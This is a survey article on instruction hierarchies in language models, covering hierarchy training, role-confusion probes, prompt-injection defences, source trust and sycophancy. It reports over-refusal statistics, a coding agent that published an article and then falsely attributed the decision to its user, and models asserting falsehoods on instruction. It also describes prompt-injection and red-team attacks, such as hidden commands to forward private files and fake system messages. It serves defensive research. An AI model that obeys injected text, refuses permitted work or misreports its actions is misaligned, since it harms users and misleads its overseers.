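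Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024, with system, user and tool levels, and trained a model to follow it. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user. In 2025 Zheng and colleagues took an existing set of instructions that a program can check, added lower-ranked instructions that contradict them, and rewarded a model for obeying the originals. Guo and colleagues argue that many of those tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to conflict, that the attacks never changed, and that such training makes a model more likely to refuse too much.

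The researchers designed IH-Challenge to avoid these problems. The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between instructions. If a model had to count thousands of words and got the number wrong, nobody could tell whether it had misjudged the ranking or miscounted. A short Python program checks each answer, because a model acting as judge can make mistakes that the model in training learns to exploit. Only the lower-ranked message comes from an attacker, so the program can be written in advance from the higher-ranked message alone. A language model drafted the tasks and programs, along with sample answers that should pass or fail. The researchers kept a task only if its program sorted the samples correctly, and then reviewed the tasks by hand.

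Some tasks have a single constraint, such as including "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. Others combine two to six such constraints. A third group requires the model to find something in a message, such as the latest city name, and report it in a fixed format. The last group penalizes the model for over-refusal, which means refusing requests it should carry out. In one, the model is told that its password is "harmony" and isn't confidential, so it fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

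The conflicts themselves come from a second model, an attacker without safety training. For each task it goes through a loop:

1. It reads the higher-ranked instruction and writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the other model break it.
2. It tries the message on the current version of that model and learns whether the answer passed.
3. It revises the message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
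4. Its final message goes into the training prompt.

The model in training then writes several answers, and reinforcement learning makes the passing ones more likely. The attacker's parameters never change, but its messages get harder because it has to beat a model that keeps improving. The researchers also mixed in tasks such as writing and tool use, so that the model wouldn't lose other skills.

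### What GPT-5-Mini gained and lost

The table compares GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, before and after this training. Higher numbers are better in every row except unsafe behaviour.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 hierarchy benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System–user conflicts | 84% | 95% |
| Developer–user conflicts | 83% | 95% |
| System–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
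| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's test of commands hidden in tool results | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes hidden commands | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The most encouraging result is that the training carried over to kinds of task the model hadn't practised. All the training tasks were simple enough for a short program to check, but many of the tests weren't. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it to help without giving away the answer. When a student begs for the solution to an equation, the trained model starts to factor it and asks the student for the next step. Unsafe behaviour also dropped, even though the training included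 no judgements about harmful requests.

The perfect score on hidden commands is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI had collected the attacks beforehand. Guo and colleagues therefore also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them keep revising their messages. For each combination of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, up from 33). When a second copy of the trained model checked each answer for violations, the success rate fell to 7.1%. An attacking model trained specifically to beat the finished model also gradually improved. The medical company should expect a determined attacker to get through sometimes.

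Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions barely moved, so the training seems to have made the answers less appealing without making the model less able. Guo and colleagues call the losses slight, but a five-point drop in how often people prefer the model's answers may not seem slight to a company that sells a chat product. The comparison also doesn't show whether the hierarchy tasks caused the drop or other narrow training would have done the same.

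The lack of improvement on system–developer conflicts is harder to explain. A model that had learned the ranking as a general principle should have improved on all three kinds of conflict. Perhaps the model learned mainly to distrust the kind of text that users and tools typically write, and a developer's message looks more like a legitimate order.

Developers can also try to strengthen the ranking without more training, for example by repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message or having a second model rewrite the answer. Both made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a small loss in ability. Such measures helped the trained model much less. Small gains in robustness came with larger losses in ability, and some measures reduced both.

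### More levels than roles

A fixed set of roles soon becomes too coarse to rank every source separately. In a hospital, the medical assistant might take instructions from the hospital's management, a pharmacist, a nurse, the patient, the patient's daughter and another AI agent that books appointments. OpenAI's message format has five roles, so several of these sources would have to share the user role. The later of two instructions at the same level wins, so the daughter could overrule the patient by sending her instruction after the patient's.

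A many-tier hierarchy gives each source its own level. The same conflict rule works for twelve levels as easily as for four, but the model needs a different way to find out which level a text belongs to. The application could attach a number to each message, or the system message could list the sources in order. Numbers are easy to compare, but the model can't learn from them why one source outranks another. With a list, the model also has to match each message to a name.

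Either way, the mark has to come from outside the text. Otherwise, a web page could begin with "priority 1" and outrank a nurse's notes marked "priority 3". In OpenAI's format, the application sets each message's role, and neither the model nor the message's author can change it. A many-tier system would need the same protection. Guo and colleagues tested such an attack, in which a lower-ranked message contains a fake system message that hands authority to the attacker. Their trained model resisted it better than the original model did, even though its training had not included that attack.

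More levels also mean more kinds of conflict to learn. With n levels there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs that can conflict, which is 6 for four levels and 66 for twelve. GPT-5-Mini's flat score on system–developer conflicts suggests that training on some pairs won't necessarily improve the rest. Errors add up as well. If a prompt contains twelve ranked instructions and the model handles each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole prompt right only 54% of the time. At 99% per instruction, the figure is 89%. A model could therefore do well on benchmarks with a single conflict and still be unreliable in a busy hospital.

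A single ranking may also not suit every subject. The pharmacist should outrank the nurse on doses, the nurse may outrank the pharmacist on the ward's timetable, and the patient should have the final word on whether the daughter can see the records. Developers could write a separate ranking for each subject, but the model would then have to classify each instruction by subject, which requires some of the judgement that a strict order was meant to avoid.

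Longer hierarchies also make it more important to distinguish serious violations from trivial ones. The IH-Challenge programs return only a pass or a fail, so forgetting "kiwi" costs as much as leaking a PIN. Developers could instead use the reward

r = 1 − (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ)

where vᵢ is 1 if the answer breaks instruction i and 0 if not, and sᵢ is the severity of breaking it. Suppose one version of the assistant leaks records in 1% of conversations and gets the format wrong in another 1%, while a second version never leaks but gets the format wrong in 4%. With every severity set to 1, the first version loses 0.02 points per conversation and the second 0.04, so training favours the version that leaks. With a severity of 20 for leaks, the first loses 0.21 and the second still loses 0.04.

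These severities are weights that someone has to choose. They can also backfire, because the surest way to avoid a heavy penalty for leaking is to refuse any request that mentions records.

### Refusing too much and obeying too much

Suppose the system message forbids the assistant to reveal a patient's PIN, and the patient asks how to change it. The two instructions don't conflict, so under the conflict rule the assistant should help. But Guo and colleagues measure robustness by whether the answer satisfies the highest-ranked instruction, and an assistant that refuses to discuss PINs at all also meets that standard, because it never reveals one.

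Their experiment without the over-refusal tasks shows how misleading that measure can be on its own. All four scores are averages, and higher is better.

| | All tasks | Without over-refusal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would choose the model that turns more patients away. The over-refusal tasks mostly kept training from making over-refusal worse. The full model's over-refusal score rose from 79% to 100% on tasks like those in training, but went from 91% to 90% on a separate public test.

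The opposite failure is to carry out an order that the assistant should refuse. Suppose the medical company tells the assistant to assure patients that a recalled drug is safe. Training on the hierarchy could make the assistant more likely to comply, because the programs that grade the answers check only whether the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, not whether the instruction was good. The fall in unsafe behaviour depended on a system message that contained a sensible safety policy. With a harmful policy there instead, the training might well have made the model's behaviour worse, though Guo and colleagues did not test this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt's instructions to assert falsehoods, which suggests that the risk is real.

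Teaching a model to refuse more often may reduce harmful obedience but increase over-refusal. Teaching it to defer more to the top of the ranking can increase both, since it may then apply a legitimate rule too broadly and also follow an illegitimate one. Developers therefore need to penalize refusal in some cases and reward it in others, including when the bad instruction comes from the highest-ranked message in the prompt.

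OpenAI's main protection against a harmful developer is the root level. Anthropic relies on limits on what operators can ask for and on Claude's judgement. Neither arrangement offers as much protection against the company that writes the rules. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests from Anthropic itself, but Anthropic also trains the model that has to recognise them. OpenAI has publicly promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but users normally can't see the system message, so they have no direct way to check that OpenAI is keeping its promise.

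## How a model tells who is speaking

A ranking of instructions helps only if the model can identify each passage's role. The model receives the whole chat as a single sequence of tokens, in which special marker tokens show where each message begins and ends and which role it has. When the medical assistant opens a web page, the page's text is added to the same sequence as the patient's question, between markers for the tool role.

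A model can lose track of who wrote what even when nobody is attacking it. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed five typos, then wrote that they were intentional and that the article should go live, and published it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied that Dwyer had written that message. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argues that this is a different kind of error from a hallucination or a missing permission check. The conversation alone doesn't show whether the model misread the roles or the software around it attached the wrong role marker.

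### Two cues that usually agree

A model can recognise a role from its marker or from the style of the text. Patients ask questions in the first person, web pages have headings and menus, and a reasoning model's notes to itself often begin with "The user wants". In ordinary training conversations, the marker and the style almost always indicate the same role, so a model can learn to rely on either.

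A simplified case with two roles, user and tool, shows why training may not settle the matter. Suppose the model computes

log-odds that the text is the user's = a·m + b·s

where m is 1 for a user marker and −1 for a tool marker, and s is 1 for text that reads like a user's and −1 for text that reads like a tool's. If m and s always agree, training can fix only the sum a + b. A model with a = 3 and b = 1 is 98% confident of the right role on every training example, and so is one with a = 1 and b = 3. But if a web page contains a sentence that reads like a user's request, the first model gives a 12% chance that it came from the user, and the second gives 88%.

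Pretraining may also prepare models to recognize a speaker by style better than by role markers. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models have weaker mechanisms for handling role markers because pretraining text contains so few of them.

### Measuring the role a model perceives

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, developed a way to measure which cue wins. They couldn't train a probe on ordinary conversations, because it might learn to recognise style. Instead, they took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in the markers of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, and trained a linear probe to predict the role:

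P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_q exp(w_q · h + b_q)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w_r and b_r are the numbers the probe learns for role r, and the sum covers all five roles. The probe can't identify the role from a passage's words or subject, because the same passage appears under every role. The researchers left out the markers' activations and added filler text so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role.

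The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's messages and the final answers scored 3% and 5%. Without any markers, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user markers, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

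One conversation is weak evidence, so they also tested four open models on 200 conversations with messages from real users. The table shows how strongly the probe classified those messages as user text.

| Model | Inside user markers | Inside tool markers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

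The wrong markers lowered the score by 3 to 12 points, a much smaller effect than style had. Passages also scored lower as system text the further they were from the start of the prompt, and inserting system markers did not change this. This may help explain why long system prompts tend to become less effective.

The agent also failed more often when it mistook other text for the user's. In 1,000 tests where a web page contained a command to send out a private file, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

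### What the probes can and cannot show

A linear probe shows what an observer can read from a model's activations, which may differ from what the model uses. Ye and colleagues conclude that markers and style contribute to the same internal feature. But their probe may have found a direction in the activations that both cues affect, while the model represents the marker more distinctly elsewhere.

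In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that a model's activations can reveal which of two conflicting instructions will win, even when the system message has little control over the model's behavior. They gave models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, with one in the system message and the other in the user message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Yet a probe trained on the activations predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy before the model wrote anything. A classifier given only the instructions and their wording reached 80%.

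Three standard ways of fitting the probe gave three very different directions. The researchers then tried to change the model's behaviour on four of the conflicts by adding a direction to its activations. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system message only from 13.2% to 15.6%. An average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53.0%. A very accurate probe can therefore find a direction that has little effect on the model's answer.

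The same study found that markers do affect behaviour in some models. Moving an instruction from the user message to the system message raised obedience to it in a conflict by 20 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and 45 for Gemma-4-31B, but lowered it by 29 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gpt-oss-20b result is compatible with the probe results for that model, because both conflicting instructions had the same plain wording. Style therefore didn't indicate who was speaking, and even a weak marker could decide the outcome. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) also found signs that models treat marked roles as distinct. Its probes detected decisions about system–user conflicts earlier and more strongly than decisions about conflicts between people of different social standing, and in a different direction.

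The link between perceived role and failure is better evidence than the probe scores alone, but some other feature of the wording could cause both. In a separate set of attacks, Ye and colleagues reworded the text without changing its argument, and misperception and the attacks' success rate both fell sharply. This makes a causal link more likely, although rewording changes more than the perceived role.

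Another team's results suggest that role confusion is only part of the explanation. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They measured how often a successful attack scored higher than a harmless prompt, where 50% is chance. The role probes reached 82% and 80%, while a measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the trusted instruction reached 95% and 89%. The study wasn't an exact replication because its probes measured how much the text resembled system text, not user text.

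A model can also recognise an attack and still go along with it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injected command. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action, a failure that better perception of roles wouldn't fix.

Ye and colleagues probed only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. It is therefore hard to tell why OpenAI's hierarchy training improved GPT-5-Mini. The model may have become better at recognising roles, or at recognising text that looks like an attack. Wang and colleagues found the second pattern in an older model, GPT-3.5, after fine-tuning it on conflicts between roles. They told the model to ignore its restrictions, in either the user message or the system message, and then made a request.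 The original model refused 100% of the time when the instruction was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message, so it took some account of the role. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time.

GPT-5-Mini also improved on unfamiliar tasks, so it can't have simply memorised attacks. But its score on system–developer conflicts stayed flat, which suggests that it may still rely partly on style. OpenAI could test this by running role probes on the model before and after training.

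### Training that breaks the link

The most direct remedy is to train on examples where style and role disagree. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system message set a task and the user message was text to process, even if it looked like a request. The model became much better at resisting attacks. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its answers hardly changed, because it had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, whichever message they appeared in.

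Adding training examples with the contents swapped raised the model's success rate from 33% to 96% against attempts to extract the system prompt on one test, and from 33% to 72% against attempts to take control of its answers. The model also had another shortcut, obeying whatever came first. On a simplified attack, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the main instruction. More varied examples reduced this problem too, but the researchers expect any such training to leave other shortcuts.

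They therefore tried to make the boundary between the system and user messages easier to detect. A model gives each token a position number, and they left a gap in the numbering between the two messages. If the system message ends at position k, the user message starts at k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512. Without the swapped examples, the gap raised Llama's score on the extraction test from 33% to 62%, but on the control test only from 33% to 37%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within two points of normal fine-tuning.

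### Marking every token

Role markers appear only at the edges of a message, so their signal may fade over a long web page. Some researchers instead mark every token through its embedding, the list of numbers that a model looks up for a token before any other processing. The word "forward" normally has the same embedding whether it comes from a nurse or a web page. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list that depends on the role:

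embedding = E_token(x) + E_role(r)

The model learns the role lists during fine-tuning. This raised average robustness to attacks by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation for text that the model should process but not obey. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

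The dot product of the old and new pairs is −ab + ab = 0, so the two versions of a word are at right angles. The rotation also preserves the lengths of the embeddings and the angles between them, so words in the data keep the same relations to one another. The model still needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means, but it doesn't need examples of attacks.

The researchers tested whether models separate instructions from data by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points across six models, mostly without making them less useful. On one benchmark of commands hidden in text, it reduced the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9%. The average result did not change on another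 test, in which users tried to make the model break its rules.

Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation caused the improvement. They gave the injected instructions ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones and left everything else unchanged. The model then obeyed those instructions nearly twice as often. This is stronger evidence than a probe result because they changed the role signal directly.

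In Zverev and colleagues' tests, Wu and colleagues' method gave no consistent benefit. In a model using the method, a probe could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers it did only about as well as on an ordinary model. The ordinary models already had special markers and a written explanation of which part was data, so there may have been less room for improvement.

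ASIDE has been tried only on fairly small models (7 to 13 billion parameters) and on single exchanges. It also needs the application to label each token as instruction or data. That's easy for a web page, but harder for a patient's message that contains both a question and a pasted article. If a nurse tells the assistant to follow the steps on a page of the hospital's site, the application would also have to decide whether to keep treating that page as data.

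### Changing a passage's influence at run time

Developers can also adjust how much each passage counts without retraining the model. When a model predicts the next token, units called attention heads combine information from earlier tokens:

o = Σ αₜvₜ

Here αₜ is the attention a head gives to token t, and vₜ is the token's value, a list of numbers it contributes. The model stores these values in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new word. V-Steer, a method from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), edits the cache once, before the model starts its answer. It finds the heads where the lower-ranked instruction contributes more than the higher-ranked one to the first word of the answer. In those heads, it multiplies the higher-ranked instruction's values by 3.5 and the lower-ranked one's by 0.25.

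Suppose a head gives the system's instruction an attention weight of 0.2 and the user's 0.6, and their values are equally strong. After the edit, their contributions are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.15, so the system's instruction counts for more.

In controlled tests with conflicting instructions, V-Steer raised the rate at which three Llama and Qwen models followed the system message from under 18% to between 70% and 92%. Adding a reminder to the system message raised that rate to at most 32%. On a broader benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B, V-Steer scored 70.8% on following rules but only 39.1% on safety, compared with 64.9% and 85.5% for the best trained model.

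V-Steer doesn't make a model any better at recognising who is speaking, because the application has to supply the ranking and locate the conflicting instructions. A simpler version avoids locating them by turning down the whole user message, which also weakens the question the model is supposed to answer. With the default settings, Zeng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting limited the loss to 1.9 points, while obedience on one set of conflicts still rose from 6.8% to 60.6%. If the medical company turned down a whole web page, the assistant might ignore the command to forward records but also make less use of the page's dosing figures.

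## Whose claims and examples models follow in a prompt

An assistant that refuses a web page's command still has to decide whether to believe the page's dosing figures. A patient using the assistant may have read a different dose elsewhere, and the assistant may have learned a third in training. A ranking of whose instructions to follow doesn't settle which dose to believe, because the doses are claims rather than instructions.

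### Institutions, individuals and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied such conflicts with fictional people, buildings and products, so that no model could already know the answer. They showed a model two tables about the same thing that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and made it choose between the two values. If table A has one source and table B another, then

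source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

If a model chooses A half the time without sources, and 65% of the time when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, it prefers the agency by 15 percentage points. The sources were invented too, so the reputations of real newspapers and agencies could not affect the results.

All 13 open models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users, and government agencies came first overall. The models also favored sources with larger circulations or more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models usually chose an answer even when they could say that the question couldn't be answered.

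Repeating a claim reversed the models' preference for the government over social media users. When two users each supplied a table that contradicted the government's, every model switched to the users' value. The models also switched when one user's table appeared twice, which is harder to justify than trusting two witnesses over one. They kept the government's value when a single table carried both users' names. On average, preferences moved by 34 points with two users and two tables, 30 points with one user and two tables, and 6 points with two users and one table.

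A simple calculation shows how far this is from good reasoning. Suppose there are two possible doses, equally likely at the start. The hospital's website is right 90% of the time, and each forum user is right 60% of the time. If they make mistakes independently and n users contradict the hospital, the odds in favour of the hospital's figure are

(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4)ⁿ = 9 / 1.5ⁿ

The hospital's figure has an 86% chance of being right when one user contradicts it and an 80% chance when two do. It takes six users to make the figure more likely wrong than right. Pasting in one user's post twice should not change these odds, but the models reacted strongly to extra text and only weakly to extra users.

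Asking the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. The researchers then fine-tuned the small Gemma 3 4B so that its answers with a repeated table matched its earlier answers without one. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government table competed with an unattributed one, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. A developer could also have deleted the duplicate table in this artificial setting, but copies on the web are harder to find because people reword them.

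### Familiar names

Real sources have reputations, which can affect what models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items with equivalent content, attributed to different news outlets, journals or shops. The larger models tended to have strong preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with one another. Some preferences made sense, such as choosing papers credited to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons on health but only 19% on computer vision. Others are hard to justify. Some models preferred news accounts with fewer followers, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but 53% under its social media handle.

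The researchers also used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article for each event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, so their preference depended partly on the name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

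Such preferences can leave users with worse results. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better item from a site it avoided, the model typically took the worse item 68% of the time. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

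Some of those choices may not have been mistakes, because a shop's name can be evidence about things the search result leaves out. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, the preference for the favoured shop fell by between 3 and 28 points in all five models tested. The models had apparently been using the name to guess the price. Telling them that the web address had no bearing on the price made almost no difference.

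Song and colleagues also showed how training can produce such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops. If one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose it in 70% to 75% of pairs where both products were equally good. If it had the better product in 20% of the training pairs, they chose it about a quarter of the time. This resembles the earlier experiments on implicit meta-learning, except that here the training directly rewarded choices between sources. Developers can also use this kind of training to remove a preference. All three models initially favoured Amazon over other shops, and training on pairs where Amazon had the better product exactly half the time reduced its share from 54%–63% to about 50%.

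### Users against documents

A user's claim can conflict with a document's claim, and either can conflict with what the model learned in training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, measured the influence of all three in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They added right or wrong claims to multiple-choice questions and attributed each claim to the user or a document, keeping the wording as similar as possible.

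They then estimated an odds ratio for each source, which is the factor by which a correct claim from that source multiplies the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on everyday-knowledge questions, the ratio was 7.9 for the user and 10.5 for a document. The model's own knowledge mattered most, since answering correctly without any claim in the prompt was associated with a ratio of 70.

Models gave more weight to documents than to users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, shifted models towards documents. In the Llama family, the user's odds ratio divided by the document's fell from an average of 1.19 to 0.85, so the base models favoured the user and the post-trained models favoured the document. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. This is surprising if training on human approval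 mainly teaches models to agree with the user.

The ratio only compares users with documents, but both easily swayed most models. Li and colleagues call a model impressionable if it usually accepts a correct claim after getting a question wrong, but also abandons a correct answer more than half the time when given a false claim. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the question set and the source. Fine-tuning on varied combinations of right and wrong claims made models better at telling them apart.

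### Does influence follow reliability?

*Brand-as-Memory* changed only the outlet's name at the top of a screenshot of an article and asked a model whether the source was credible. The model's ranking of eight well-known outlets closely followed professional ratings, with a correlation of 0.88, although it rated the *Daily Mail* too highly. But the outlet's name affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as whether the article was well sourced.

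Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, removed the guesswork about reputation by stating a source's accuracy outright. They used 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages, and turned off extended reasoning where they could. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with lines such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option C". The option was always wrong. These are the shares of originally correct answers that each model gave up for the suggested one:

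| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-5.4 did best and Gemma worst at the highest reliability. But the models had no way to know that the source was always wrong. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability a of being right, and the source is right with probability r. If they make mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong options, the odds that the source is right and not the model are

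r(1 − a) / (a(1 − r))

This is greater than 1 whenever r is greater than a, so the model should switch if the source is more reliable than the model is confident. A model that is 70% sure should keep its answer if the source is right half the time and switch if the source is right 90% of the time.

By this standard, Gemma's steep rise could be reasonable. Qwen's pattern is harder to defend, since it followed a usually wrong source as often as a usually right one. GPT-5.4's pattern would make sense only if it was more than 90% sure of nearly every answer it got right. Without a hint it answered 46% of the questions correctly, so some of its correct answers were probably guesses.

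Ravikiran and Vohra warn against using the table to judge whether models defer too much or trust sources optimally. That would require data on the models' confidence and real evidence of the source's competence. They also don't report how often an irrelevant sentence made a model switch to the same wrong option, so the smallest figures may be noise.

All four models switched to the wrong option more often when the hint attributed it to "a subject expert", with no accuracy given, than when it attributed it to a source said to be right 90% of the time. With the expert hint, GPT-5.4 switched in 17% of cases and Gemma in 66%. Across the models, the expert hint led them to abandon 41.1% of their originally correct answers, compared with 12.5% for a majority of people who had seen the question. A patient who writes "my specialist says" may influence the medical assistant more than one who gives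 the specialist's actual record.

### When the only source is a bad one

Comparing two sources is easier for a model than rejecting the only one available. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) is a benchmark of "synthetic media literacy" that tests both. GPT-4o wrote its documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy tracts. Most of the documents are labelled with a matching web address.

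In one task, each model received a single untrustworthy document, 15 irrelevant ones, and a question that only the untrustworthy document answered. The instructions told it to ignore unreliable sources and to say "I don't know" if it had nothing better. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the document's answer almost every time. Models, especially those that reasoned before answering, did much better in another task, where a reliable document contradicted the untrustworthy one. When asked directly, models could also correctly say which sources were more trustworthy.

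So a model can rank two sources correctly and still repeat the worse one when it is the only source available. The medical assistant would face this problem if a forum post were the only page that gave a dose for a rare drug. The test covered 2025 models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, so its error rates may not apply to current ones. A developer could rerun it on newer models with freshly generated documents, which could not have been in their training data.

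### Sycophancy: pleasing the user or updating on evidence?

Factual sycophancy is when a model endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. The usual explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training teaches models to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. In their view, models generally revise their answers in response to information in the prompt, and sycophancy occurs when they give too much weight to a user's unsupported claim.

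One study tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) on questions that the models could answer correctly. Each prompt included a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, and the study varied who made the claim. Experts, reference works and groups of agreeing sources persuaded the models far more often than the user did, and sources with a higher stated accuracy had more effect. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. However, an unsupported claim was more persuasive coming from the user than from a neutral third party.

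The researchers then separated the user's role as a source from their role as an audience. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and in both cases that only accuracy counted. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please a particular reader. It is weaker evidence against the approval explanation as a whole, because models could keep a habit learned from raters no matter who is reading. The two accounts are compatible if approval taught models to give the user's word too much weight.

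The dispute matters in practice because reducing sycophancy can also make a model less responsive to credible sources. In a comparison where half the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 accepted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still accepted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 accepted it 98% of the time. System prompts that warned models against sycophancy and mentioned only the user also made them less likely to accept what credible sources said.

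To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B directly. For a parameter w and the loss ℓ on a sycophantic answer, they estimated the effect of setting w to zero as

change in loss ≈ −w × (∂ℓ/∂w)

A large positive score means that removing the parameter should make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers protected the parameters that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set 1,000 of the highest-scoring others, out of billions in total, to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed about the same, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools.

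When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from such reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy. The two behaviours therefore share some parameters, but others may be specific to users. The researchers did not find consistent evidence that the same parameters support other kinds of sycophancy, such as overpraising a user's work. A company that trains its medical assistant to stand firm when patients insist on a wrong dose should also check that it still accepts a pharmacist's correction.

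### Training a model to believe the prompt

Developers can also train a model to accept claims from one part of the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* fine-tunes models on text that states a fact inside a special marker, followed by documents that assume the fact is true. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The starting rate was low partly because the original model often acted on a fact but said the prompt had supplied it.

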